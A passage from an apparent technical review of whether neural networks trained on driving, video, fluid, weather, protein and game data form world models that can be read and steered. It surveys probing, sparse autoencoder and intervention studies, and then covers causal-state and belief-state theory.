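| Direction | Straight if the heading changed by less than 15° in total, otherwise left or right, with a separate category for stationary objects |
| Speed | Low below 25 km/h, moderate up to 50 km/h, high above that, or backwards |
| Acceleration | Decelerating if the distance covered was less than 0.9 times what the initial speed would give, accelerating if it was more than 1.1 times, otherwise constant |
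| Type | Kind of road user, such as vehicle or pedestrian |

On data from the self-driving company Waymo, a linear probe identified the speed category 94.5% of the time, compared with about 62% for always answering "low". But past speed is one of the network's inputs, and Taş and Wagner report no probe on the raw input, so the score doesn't show that the network computed anything beyond what it was given. Agent type was the easiest of the four properties to read and is the only one that is a trait.

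They then built *control vectors*, much like the chess skill vector, from the differences between activations for opposite categories, such as low and high speed. Adding the speed vector changed the forecast speed almost in proportion to the vector's size, with a correlation of 0.99 for changes of up to 50% either way. In one example, a faster car also took a different route that still followed the lanes. When they halved the future speeds in the test data, adding a speed vector of matching strength cut the forecasting error by 64%.

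Speed is therefore editable in the network trained on Waymo's data. Control was much weaker on the Argoverse 2 dataset, where the vector could reduce speed by at most 3%. The direction vector was also unreliable. In one example, a strong push to the right made a left-turning car stand still.

The evidence for type is weaker still. The vector from pedestrian to vehicle was only 11 degrees from the speed vector and 7 degrees from the acceleration vector, whereas the speed and direction vectors were 123 degrees apart. Adding the type vector may therefore do little more than make the road user move faster. To show that the network represents type separately, an edit would have to make a slow pedestrian move like a slow car, for example by keeping to the lane.

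Predicting where another driver will go comes closer to representing an intention. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could predict the positions of nearby vehicles one to four seconds ahead from the activations of three networks, two that learned to drive and one that forecasts paths. The probes did better on the activations than on the raw input. In the network that learned by imitating recorded drivers, the improvement was largest for simple movements such as driving straight, and much smaller for turning and reversing. The probes therefore improved least on movements that depend heavily on what the driver means to do, since the future position of a car driving straight follows mostly from its speed.

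Jeon and colleagues also found that the driving networks often represented the relevant vehicle too late when a collision was near. When they corrected a mistaken prediction inside a network, its plan for its own car became safer. However, they read the plan with another probe, so this doesn't show that the car would have driven differently.

Networks that predict driving scenes as images provide less evidence. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined three networks that both predict scenes and plan. They could tell moving cars from parked ones, and red lights from green, with an average accuracy of 68 to 76%, where guessing gives 50%. Their test set had only 66 images, which were labeled automatically. In two hand-picked scenes, changing features associated with cars or roads made the network's own car slow down and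 avoid a crash. However, these changes were about 10 and 2.5 times as large as the activations they altered, and braking prevents many crashes whatever the reason for it. Tao and colleagues did not test whether the network represents what other drivers intend.

### Genie's latent actions

A video of someone playing a game shows what the character does but not which buttons the player presses. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, trained a learned simulator to recover something like the buttons from 30,000 hours of two-dimensional platform games. One part of Genie looks at the frames so far and at the next frame, then chooses one of eight codes, called *latent actions*:

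$$a_t = E(x_1, \dots, x_t, x_{t+1})$$

During training, a second part has to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and this code:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = D(x_1, \dots, x_t, a_t)$$

Genie has only eight codes to choose from for each frame, so a code can carry only three bits of information and has to capture the change that helps most in predicting the next frame. In a platform game, that change is often the character's action. After training, a person chooses the code, and Genie generates a next frame that matches it.

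The codes kept the same meaning across different starting pictures, including sketches and photographs unlike the training videos. Bruce and colleagues also used the codes to label videos of skilled play in CoinRun, a game Genie had almost certainly never seen, and trained a program to imitate the labels. With 200 examples to link the codes to the real buttons, the program did as well as one trained on the real button presses.

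Genie can separate a controllable change from the rest of a scene without labels, but this is not yet a representation of an actor. Genie infers each code from the next frame, so the code records what has just happened and doesn't predict what the player will choose. Genie's designers also built the codes to control the output, so being able to change the next frame by changing a code isn't evidence of an emergent representation like the one in Othello-GPT. Bruce and colleagues did not test whether Genie represents a player's skill or goal.

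The codes may not even follow the actor. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) related a simplified version of the method to principal component analysis, which finds the largest variations in data whatever their cause. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) found that a similar method performed poorly when simulated robots moved in front of changing backgrounds with a shaking camera. Supplying the true actions for 2.5% of the data made the resulting programs perform 4.2 times better on average. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) also found that changes unrelated to the actor leak from the next frame into the code. In ordinary video, a code may therefore represent the camera's movement as easily as a person's.

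### Goals

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that networks represent agents' goals. The networks were trained on records of what agents observed and did. The agents had to visit coloured places in a set order, avoiding walls and ignoring other colours. Some moved on a grid, while others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The records didn't name the goals, and the networks learned mainly to predict each agent's next action.

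In the grid world, a linear probe could read which place the agent was heading for, and the reading became more confident as the agent revealed its goal by moving. Kobayashi and colleagues then froze the networks and trained a small controller for each goal, which changes the activations $h$ in one layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + Uh$$

Switching on the controllers in a given order made the network visit the places in that order, with a high success rate. This worked even for longer tasks and for orders that had not appeared in training. As in Othello, interventions worked best near the middle of the network, although the goal could still be decoded with probes from the last layer.

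These goals can be decoded, and the controllers also worked out of distribution. It is less certain that the goals can be edited, because each controller learned from labelled examples of agents pursuing its goal. The controller may therefore have supplied part of the behaviour, as adapters on image generators may. Editing the goal along the probe's direction would be a stricter test. Because the networks predicted actions in two simple environments, the result is also weak evidence about generators trained on video of people.

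### Beliefs in generated video

No intervention study appears to have shown that a video generator represents goals or beliefs. The available tests assess only the finished videos. In *MindWorldBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 generators a starting picture and a description of what a person in it wants, notices or believes, without saying what the person does. For example, if a man believes that an object is in a box that is actually empty, the video should show him opening that box.

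Veo 3.1 showed the intended behaviour in 59.5% of videos, Kling in 47.2% and LTX-2.3 in only 11.9%. All 11 generators scored at least 3.8 out of 5 for picture quality. Another AI model judged the videos and agreed with the majority of ten human experts on 92% of a sample of 100. The generators often showed people acting on the facts instead of their own beliefs. *SVBench* (2025), a benchmark of social reasoning, also concluded that video generators fail to capture the beliefs and intentions behind people's actions.

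Success or failure on such tests doesn't settle what a generator represents. The description states the belief in words, so a generator can succeed by linking the description to an action, without working out from the video what the person has seen. A generator may also represent the belief but fail to animate the action. In many failed videos, the person did neither of the two things that would have shown which box they had in mind.

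Researchers have found representations of characters' beliefs in a different kind of model, which takes video as input and answers questions in words. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) used linear probes on the attention heads of LLaVA-Next-Video to read out what characters in a simple grid world believed, including their false beliefs. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) also intervened on the attention heads of such models. But these models are built on language models, so they may have learned to represent beliefs from text, which often states outright what people want and believe, rather than from video.

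## Does the same happen with scientific and sensor data?

Human choices shape video as well as text, since whoever films a scene usually points the camera at something and keeps it in view. A grid of air pressures has no such framing. *Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is therefore less reason to expect a model trained on physics data to represent human concepts such as "vortex". If the model represents them anyway, they probably come from the physical process itself.

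Scientific data also allow stricter tests. Simulators supply exact labels, as they did for the orbit-trained transformer, and the governing equations are often known, so researchers can check whether a prediction still obeys them after an edit. But the input often contains most of the state. A weather model receives wind, temperature and pressure as numbers, so reading them from its activations shows little about what the model has learned. It is more interesting to find something the input doesn't list, such as a cyclone represented as a single object.

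### Adding vortices to a simulated fluid

Walrus is a transformer trained to predict the next state of fluids, gases and other physical systems from their previous states. Its training data came from The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of simulations. Fear and colleagues first studied shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other. In some simulations the layers stay smooth, or laminar, and in others they roll up into vortices.

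The researchers recorded activations from 18 simulations with vortices and 10 laminar ones in the last block of the transformer, just before a decoder turns them back into physical fields. They standardised the activations, then subtracted the laminar average from the vortex average separately for every position and time. Karvonen used a similar subtraction with weak and strong chess players, but not separately for every position and time. The researchers then added this difference, $\Delta$, to the activations at every step of a new prediction, at a strength set relative to the size of the activations, and rescaled the result to the activations' original length.

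Subtracting the direction made two vortices fade into a smooth flow. This could have a dull explanation, because Walrus predicts the change from one step to the next. An edit that merely cancelled the changes would leave the fluid in its smooth starting state. Fear and colleagues therefore also added the direction to a laminar flow, and well-formed vortices appeared at strengths of about 0.4 to 0.5. They found directions for two other properties in the same way:

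| Property | Simulations compared | Direction added | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vorticity | With vortices or laminar | Vortices form | Vortices fade |
| Diffusion | Same viscosity, but diffusion 50 times as strong in one group | Boundary between the fluids blurs | Boundary sharpens |
| Speed | Every second frame or every frame | Vortex forms earlier | Vortex forms later |

To try the directions on other systems, the researchers averaged $\Delta$ over all positions, which leaves a single vector with no spatial pattern. In a fluid heated from below, adding the vorticity vector increased convection and subtracting it reduced convection. In a simulation of colliding gases, adding the vorticity vector produced more swirls, especially along shock fronts. Adding the speed vector made the fronts move faster. In a chemical reaction where spots of one substance drift through another,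 adding the vorticity vector turned the spots into spirals, even though no fluid flows in that system.

### What the Walrus experiment didn't measure

Fear and colleagues judged all these results by looking at pictures of the fields. They give no success rate and no comparison with random directions, although vorticity is easy to calculate from the predicted velocities $u$ and $v$:

$$\omega = \frac{\partial v}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial u}{\partial y}$$

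A plot of $\omega$ against steering strength, for the vortex direction and for random ones, would have made the evidence much stronger. The comparison with random directions matters because a shear flow close to instability can roll up after almost any disturbance. Fear and colleagues found that weak steering was enough to produce vortices when the flow was already close to forming them. When it was further away, the steering had to be so strong that it distorted the pressure and velocity fields. The chemical system also forms spirals by itself at other settings, so the edit may just have switched it from one pattern to another. However, instability doesn't explain why subtracting the direction removed vortices.

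The full direction has a separate value for every position, so it may contain a rough picture of a vortex, much like the edit that reversed a rolling ball in video generators. Two results suggest this. Subtracting the full direction from a laminar flow turned the pressure pattern upside down instead of flattening it, and in the heated fluid, adding and subtracting it both increased convection. The averaged vector can't contain a picture, and its effects did reverse with its sign, so it is better evidence that Walrus has something like a general variable for rotation. In shear flow, the averaged vector produced a smaller and less well-formed vortex than the full direction did, even at a strength of 0.7, but the other fields looked more natural.

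Because the edit comes just before the decoder, it may also add a vortex to the output without affecting how Walrus calculates the flow, a possibility Fear and colleagues raise. They could test this by steering for only the first few steps. If the vortex kept developing as a real one would after the steering stopped, Walrus would be simulating it.

### A cyclone in a weather model

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. It works on a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe, with 512 numbers at each point in each of its 16 processing layers. It is a graph neural network, not a transformer, and passes information along the mesh's connections.

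MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, examined the eighth layer with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions $d_k$ from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Their main version has 4,096 directions, called features, but at most 32 of the weights $z_k$ can be non-zero at any one point. Unlike a probe, it is trained without labels, so the researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, though they need labels afterwards to work out what each feature follows.

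The feature that best matched tropical cyclones had an F1 score of 0.48 against storm outlines from 2019 to 2021. If the feature and the outlines cover equally large areas, that score means about half of each area overlaps. The best single neuron scored only 0.01, so no individual neuron tracks cyclones. But a linear probe on all 512 numbers, or on the weather fields themselves, would have been a harder baseline to beat.

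MacMillan and Ouellette also trained a sparse autoencoder on an untrained GraphCast. Its features followed daily and seasonal cycles too, so those cycles alone aren't evidence of learning. Most of its strongest features stayed active in fixed regions, whereas those from the trained network moved with the weather. Some of the trained network's features followed GraphCast's mesh instead of the atmosphere. None of the sparse autoencoders had a feature that reliably identified atmospheric blocking, in which a stalled pressure pattern holds the weather in place. The best F1 score was 0.1.

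Two features rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice, but acknowledge that they show only a correlation. Any feature that follows the polar seasons would correlate with sea ice, so years with unusually little ice for the season would be a better test.

### Making a hurricane stronger

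They then took the forecast for Hurricane Ida from 28 August 2021, when the storm was rapidly intensifying, and multiplied the cyclone feature's weight by $1 + \gamma$ at every step for ten days. Higher values of $\gamma$ produced stronger winds and lower pressure, and lower values did the reverse. Except at the highest setting, $\gamma = 0.5$, the storm kept roughly the same path and still weakened over land. Other cyclones responded similarly.

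The equations of the atmosphere allow a further check that isn't available for a generated picture. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward push of the pressure difference should nearly balance the outward effect of the spinning wind:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v$$

$Z$ is the height of a surface of equal pressure, $r$ the distance from the eye, $v$ the speed of the wind around the eye, and $f$ a factor for the Earth's rotation. At Ida's latitude, $f$ is about 0.00007 per second. At 50 kilometres from the eye, the pressure difference must supply an inward acceleration of 0.0535 metres per second squared to balance a wind of 50 metres per second, and 0.0762 to balance a wind of 60. An edit that raises the wind speed by a fifth therefore has to raise this acceleration by 42%, and an edit that changed only the wind speed would break the balance.

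For moderate values of $\gamma$, the edited storms kept this balance. They also roughly obeyed conservation of mass and the usual relation between pressure and height. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the storm grew out of control and became unphysical.

This is considerably better evidence than the pictures from Walrus, because the researchers measured the effect and checked it against physical laws. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that later layers may have repaired an unrealistic edit, so the balance may be due more to those layers than to the feature. They also don't report how scaling other features compares. Multiplication leaves a weight of zero unchanged, so it can change a storm that GraphCast already represents but can't create one over calm water. Creating one would be closer to placing a disc on an empty square in Othello.

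A later study makes the feature look less like a fixed part of GraphCast. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points on the eighth layer, and tested them on 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. Across the five, the best feature's median F1 score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. In one autoencoder, different features best matched the storms' position and the shape of their pressure field. Information about cyclones evidently appears in all five, but how it splits into features depends partly on the autoencoder.

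Liu and colleagues also compared each layer's best feature with the storm's current position and its position six hours later. The feature matched the later position better only from the eighth layer onwards, as one would expect if GraphCast gradually turns the present state into a forecast. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) uses several weather models' own decoders to turn their intermediate activations into weather maps, and describes a similar gradual refinement of individual weather features such as fronts. Liu and colleagues did no interventions, and say their results don't show that GraphCast uses the features they found.

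### Electric charge in protein-folding models

The best causal evidence outside pictures and games comes from protein-folding models. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Part of the chain may coil into a helix, or double back on itself to form a hairpin of two neighbouring strands. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, which predict a protein's shape from its amino acids. Each model keeps one vector for every amino acid and another for every pair, and updates both over dozens of blocks.

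The researchers first copied activations from a hairpin in one protein into a helix in another, or the reverse. In about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts, the edited stretch took on the copied shape. When they edited one block at a time, copying the vectors for single amino acids worked in early blocks, and copying the vectors for pairs worked in later blocks, which make up most of the network in Boltz-1. Copying pair vectors also created contacts between distant parts of a chain in 46 to 73% of cases, compared with 6 to 9% for random changes of the same size.

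Linear probes could predict the distance between two amino acids from the late pair vectors, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. This is expected, because the models were trained to output the protein's shape, which determines every distance. Electric charge is more interesting because the training labels don't include it. Two kinds of amino acid are negatively charged and three count as positive. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average activations for the negative kinds from the average for the positive kinds to get a charge direction. They then added this direction along one of two neighbouring helices and subtracted it along the other, without changing the amino acids in the input.

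The two stretches moved together, as expected, because opposite charges attract. Hairpins formed in all three models when the researchers steered the early blocks. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms further apart, almost twice the 5.5 ångströms that Lu and colleagues use as the distance between touching strands. Random directions of matching size had weaker effects. A direction for water-repelling amino acids instead turned the edited side of a helix outwards.

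A probe for charge alone would have shown little, since charge follows from the kind of amino acid in the input. The models had to learn how charge affects the shape, and the steering shows that they use this. But they may not represent the force between charges. Natural hairpins often have oppositely charged amino acids facing each other, and steering may make a model treat an amino acid as one of those kinds. Replacing the amino acids in the input and comparing the predicted shapes would help distinguish the two explanations. The edits also broke chains and made atoms overlap in some proteins. Nobody knows what shape a protein with such altered charges would take, so the results can't be checked exactly, as they can in Othello.

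### Learning from sequences alone

Models trained only on sequences would be a closer match to Othello-GPT, because their training data doesn't include shapes. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, announced that "a world model emerges" in ESMC, a language model trained on 2.8 billion protein sequences. Its evidence is that 15 to 88% of the proteins Biohub designed, depending on the format, attached to their targets in the laboratory. But the designs came from a second model, ESMFold2, which turns ESMC's representations into shapes, and their success doesn't show how either model reached them. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* reports steering a sequence model towards more active enzymes, although the activity was predicted, not measured in the laboratory.

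Genome models provide counterexamples. Evo 2 learned to predict DNA, which is written in the letters A, C, G and T. A sparse autoencoder found a feature in it for viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting such DNA, found that the feature worked cleanly in some genomes but was noisy in others. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) examined whether genome models have learned that some regulatory sequences work only in the right place. The one-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 scored one such sequence higher in the wrong place than in the right one. Its scores correlated almost perfectly (0.961) with the share of A and T in the DNA, which is the kind of surface regularity that sceptics expect. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) found that Evo 2 also falls short of capturing how DNA folds inside the cell.

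### How far the evidence extends

Three of these cases go beyond decodability, but only the protein study both measured its effects and compared them with random changes:

| Model and property | Intervention | Effect measured numerically | Random changes for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walrus, vortices | Adding a direction | No | No |
| GraphCast, cyclones | Scaling a feature | Yes | No |
| GraphCast, sea ice | None | – | – |
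| Folding models, charge | Adding a direction | Yes | Yes |
| Evo 2, viral DNA | None | – | – |

The three successes are fairly independent of the earlier evidence. The models learned from physical fields and molecules rather than photographs or video, and GraphCast also has a different architecture. These results make it unlikely that steerable representations appear only in models trained on material that people composed.

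These studies are much weaker evidence of how often such representations appear. Each team chose a property with large, visible effects, and the failures with atmospheric blocking and DNA suggest that other properties would have given worse results. The weather research also focuses on GraphCast, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet applied such methods extensively to weather models.

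There is even less evidence from raw sensor data. Walrus was trained on simulations, and GraphCast on a weather record that combines observations with the output of a conventional physics-based model. That record is smoother and more consistent than raw readings from weather stations and satellites. The inputs to the road-user forecasters are closer to sensor data, but they too are clean tracks of each vehicle and pedestrian. A model that had to find the objects in raw radar or seismic signals would have a harder task, and success there would be stronger evidence that world models emerge generally.

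## Under what conditions does a steerable world model form?

Researchers have edited the board in Othello-GPT almost perfectly, but they could reverse a rolling ball in video generators less than half the time. These models differ in data, size, architecture and training, so we can't tell which difference matters by comparing them. Brodjian and colleagues removed most of the differences by training the same transformer, with eight layers and about 25 million parameters, on ten versions of two small worlds. They changed only the rules of each world or how much of it was visible to the network.

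### Two worlds with adjustable rules

One world is Othello, in four versions:

| Version | Where a player may place a disc | Do trapped discs flip? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Where it traps opposing discs | Yes, 2.2 per move on average |
| Adjacent placement | Next to one of the player's own discs | Yes, 0.27 per move on average |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | Next to one of the player's own discs | No |
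| Standard placement, no flipping | Where it encloses opposing discs | No |

The last version is the checkerboard game from the earlier discussion of baselines, in which a disc's colour follows from its square.

In the other world, Rayworld, mentioned earlier, an observer looks out over a flat area where two discs drift in straight lines at constant speed. From the observer, 128 rays fan out, and each registers the brightness of the first disc it hits, or 0 if it hits nothing. A frame is a row of these 128 numbers, and the network learns to predict the next row. No number gives a disc's distance, but a nearer disc covers more rays and may hide the other one. Eight numbers describe the full state, a two-dimensional position and velocity for each disc. Some versions have larger discs and as few as five rays, and in another the discs vanish for up to 12 frames.

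All the networks closed at least 99% of the gap between a guess that ignores the past and the best possible prediction, so weak prediction can't explain any failure to edit them.

### Scoring an edit

Both worlds run on a simulator, which supplies the correct answer for any edit. Brodjian and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in Othello, or moved one disc to a random place in Rayworld, and had the simulator work out what should come next. They then tried to make the same change inside the network. Their main score, the *Edit Index*, covers only the squares or rays that the edit should affect:

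$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{old}}$ is the distance between the network's prediction and what would have happened without the edit, and $d_{\text{new}}$ is the distance between the prediction and what should happen after the edit. Suppose that moving a disc should change one ray from 0.8 to 0, and the edited network predicts 0.2. Then $d_{\text{old}}$ is 0.6, $d_{\text{new}}$ is 0.2, and the index is 0.5. A perfect edit scores +1, and a prediction that exactly matches the unedited outcome scores −1. An edit counts as successful if it scores at least +0.4 and reduces the error over the whole output by at least a quarter.

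The researchers made edits in three ways. Two of them are the familiar kinds of steering, one with a linear probe and one with a nonlinear probe. The third uses an *inverse map*, a small network $g$ that works in the opposite direction from a probe. It learns to predict the activations from the simulator's state:

$$h_{\text{new}} = g(\text{edited state})$$

The researchers fitted $g$ on about 1.2 million pairs of states and activations, with no examples of edits. To make an edit, they replaced the network's activation vector in one layer with the output of $g$ and ran the remaining layers. An inverse map can therefore succeed even if the network has no separate direction for position.

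### Readable worlds that resist steering

The probe scores below are $R^2$ for Rayworld. For Othello, they are the share of errors the probe avoids compared with always guessing each square's most common state.

| World | Linear probe on the input | Linear probe on an untrained network | Linear probe on the trained network | Edit Index, linear probe | Edit Index, inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
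| Othello, standard | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Othello, adjacent placement | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Othello, adjacent placement, no flipping | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard placement, no flipping | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.87 | −0.10 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, vanishing discs | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.91 | +0.02 | +0.51 |
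| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.89 | +0.21 | +0.71 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.85 | +0.14 | +0.81 |

In Othello, every simplification of the rules made the board harder to edit, even though the board is most readable in the two versions without flipping. The middle scores are rough, since the linear probe's score with adjacent placement varied by about 0.25 when the researchers retrained the networks from other random starting points. This variation is much too small to explain the difference between standard Othello and the versions without flipping.

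The failure is unsurprising when every game produces the same checkerboard, because the training data contain no examples of what follows when a disc has the other colour. The network therefore had no chance to learn how to respond to an edit. The failure is more puzzling in the version with adjacent placement and no flipping, where legal moves still depend on colour.

That network can be edited under special conditions. An inverse map fitted only at the twentieth move scored +0.86 there. It also worked at nearby moves by the same player, but failed at every move by the other player. The network therefore seems not to use a single code for the board throughout a game. One plausible reason is that a disc keeps its original colour, so the network can look up the move that placed it instead of compiling a board. Consistent with this explanation, the general inverse map's score rose from −0.03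 to +0.40 when the researchers made the edit at both the current move and the move that placed the disc.

In Rayworld with 128 rays, a linear probe could read the state well. Steering along the probe's directions failed, but steering with the inverse map worked. The good probe scores are weak evidence of learning because nonlinear probes did almost as well on untrained networks as on trained ones, except when the discs vanished. With 8 or 5 rays, training didn't improve even the linear probe's scores.

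Steering also failed in a version where training had clearly made position more readable. The researchers shaded each disc so that any small movement changed the brightness of every ray on it. The linear probe scored 0.62 on an untrained network and 0.96 on the trained one, but steering with it scored only −0.09.

### What the inverse map writes

Comparing layers suggests why the two worlds behave differently. In standard Othello, the inverse map worked only after the fourth and fifth layers. Blocking the last two layers from reading earlier moves hardly affected predictions, but blocking every layer from the fifth onward hurt them much more. The network apparently assembles a board in its first half and then works from that board alone, as the earlier layer-by-layer edits also suggested.

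Brodjian and colleagues found no such stage in Rayworld. The inverse map's score rose gradually, from −0.23 at the input to +0.44 after the third layer and +0.59 after the sixth. When they passed intermediate activations straight to the output, a rough next frame appeared after the third layer and most of the final frame after the fifth. They propose that the network shifts recent frames and gradually cleans up the result, without computing the discs' positions in two dimensions. If so, the inverse map succeeds by writing a half-finished picture.

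As a control, they trained another small network, the same size as the inverse map, to draw frames directly from the simulator's state, and its drawings had an Edit Index of +0.61. The inverse map may therefore do most of the drawing itself, with the transformer only finishing the frame. The inverse map's success shows that it can set the next frame from the simulator's state, but not that the transformer contains a variable for position.

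The edits also didn't last. In one set of tests, the score was +0.61 in the edited frame and −0.63 in the next, because the transformer processed the old frames again and returned the disc to its original path. To make the change persist, the researchers had to replace the earlier frames with ones consistent with the edit.

Probes steered better when they classified what the observer would see. For the 8-ray world, the researchers sorted positions into 30 bins, grouping those that look the same to the observer. This raised the nonlinear probe's score from −0.07 to +0.59, while 30 evenly spaced bins raised it to only about +0.35. The choice of variable matters here, as it does with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, and the better variable describes the image more than the underlying world.

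### The causal state

Brodjian and colleagues relate these results to the *causal state*, the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. The concept comes from computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of optimal prediction. Two pasts $x$ and $x'$ belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows:

$$P(\text{future} \mid x, u) = P(\text{future} \mid x', u) \quad \text{for every } u$$

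Here $u$ stands for future inputs that the model doesn't have to predict, such as camera movements chosen by a user.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a simple process that can serve as an example. It endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, and an observer may start watching at any point:

| Digits seen so far | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the digit after next is 1 |
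|---|---|---|
| 001 | 50% | 0% |
| 101 | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 75% |

The pasts 001 and 101 belong to the same causal state. Both must end just before a random digit, so their first digit doesn't affect what comes next. The past 10 gives the same odds for the next digit but different odds for the one after that, so it belongs to a different causal state.

The hypothesis is that a network needs to keep only the distinctions that prediction requires. If the discs form the same checkerboard pattern in every Othello game, knowing which squares are full is enough to predict legal moves. In standard Othello, the colours matter, and flipping makes them a complicated function of the moves, so few shortcuts are simpler than tracking the board. More training or a larger network would not help a world model form if the network already predicts almost perfectly, since keeping more distinctions would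 not improve its predictions.

### Hiding the next viewpoint

The definition also suggests that a network must distinguish more pasts, and so keep more information, if it has to be ready for any viewpoint, because pasts that look alike from one viewpoint may look different from another. Brodjian and colleagues therefore drew each Rayworld frame from a different viewpoint. The network read a frame, then received the next viewpoint and had to predict the frame seen from there. It could use only the activations from the step before it knew the viewpoint.

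In the 8-ray world, this raised the linear probe's Edit Index from +0.21 to +0.55 and the nonlinear probe's from −0.07 to +0.42. When the network could reread the whole history after receiving the viewpoint, the scores fell to −0.79 and −0.61. With 128 rays, the linear probe's score rose only from −0.02 to +0.20, which doesn't count as a success.

This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, since the idea for the change came from the theory before the researchers tested it. However, they both varied the viewpoint and forced everything through the activations of a single step. They report no version with a fixed viewpoint and the same restriction, so the restriction may account for part of the gain.

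The causal state also doesn't fully explain the Rayworld results. In another version, every frame included the views of five observers around the discs, and a nonlinear probe could read the state from the raw frames with a score of 0.98. Different positions then nearly always lead to different futures, so a good predictor must distinguish them, but steering with the linear probe still scored only +0.02. The causal state determines which pasts a network has to tell apart, but not how it encodes the difference. The encoding also varied among the networks trained on orbits, where forces were easier to read with a short context and ellipses were easier to read with a long one.

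A steerable state therefore seems to form only if prediction depends on it and something pushes the network to gather it in one place instead of going back to the raw history. Othello's flipping rule apparently creates both conditions.

The variety of the training data may matter too. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test of continuations described earlier, which closely follows the definition of the causal state. According to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, transformers trained on random sequences formed more accurate world models than those trained on sequences that followed strategies. Each position has many more continuations in random play, so fewer pasts are interchangeable in practice. This fits the weak results of linear edits on the Othello-GPT trained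 on championship games, although that model was also trained on far less data.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

A predictor that knows the rule "0, 1, random" still has to work out where in the cycle the digits are. After seeing 10, it should consider it equally likely that a 0 or a 1 is due. Such a list of probabilities for the hidden states is a *belief state*, and an optimal observer updates it after each new digit $x$ by Bayes' rule:

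$$\eta_{\text{new}} = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\text{sum of the entries of } \eta\, T^{(x)}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the old belief, and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of producing $x$ while moving from each hidden state to each other one.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on a process with three hidden states. The possible beliefs about which state the process is in, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. A linear map from the transformer's activations to these beliefs reproduced the fractal, including on inputs not used to fit the map. When they fitted the map to beliefs shuffled among the inputs, all the points collapsed into the centre, so the fractal was not an artifact of the fitting.

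The researchers used a second process to test whether the network keeps information it doesn't need to predict the next token. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next token. The distances between the beliefs read from the network closely matched the true distances between beliefs ($R^2$ of 0.95), and matched the differences in next-token odds much less well (0.31). But the researchers could read these beliefs only from all the layers together.

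Such information is worth keeping because it may affect a later token. It has been proved mathematically that recurrent networks, which can't reread their input, must keep everything in the past that matters for the future if they are to predict as well as possible. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that the same is true of transformers, and their experiments support this. They also point out that the board in Othello or chess serves as a belief state, which would explain why networks trained on games represent boards.

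Shai and colleagues' argument assumes nearly optimal prediction, and their experiments used processes with only three to five hidden states. In a realistic game, a full list of probabilities for every possible board would not fit into the activations, so the network would have to compress it. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work, since a hand-built transformer can handle the second process without encoding the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues did no interventions. The steering experiment with penalised probes, described at the beginning, partly fills this gap, because it mostly succeeded on a small transformer trained on a three-state process.

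### Agents that achieve many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its actions change the world. The proof extracts this knowledge from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose the agent can try either to have a door open on most of ten attempts or to have it stay shut on most of them. A competent agent's choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely, and further choices narrow down the probability.

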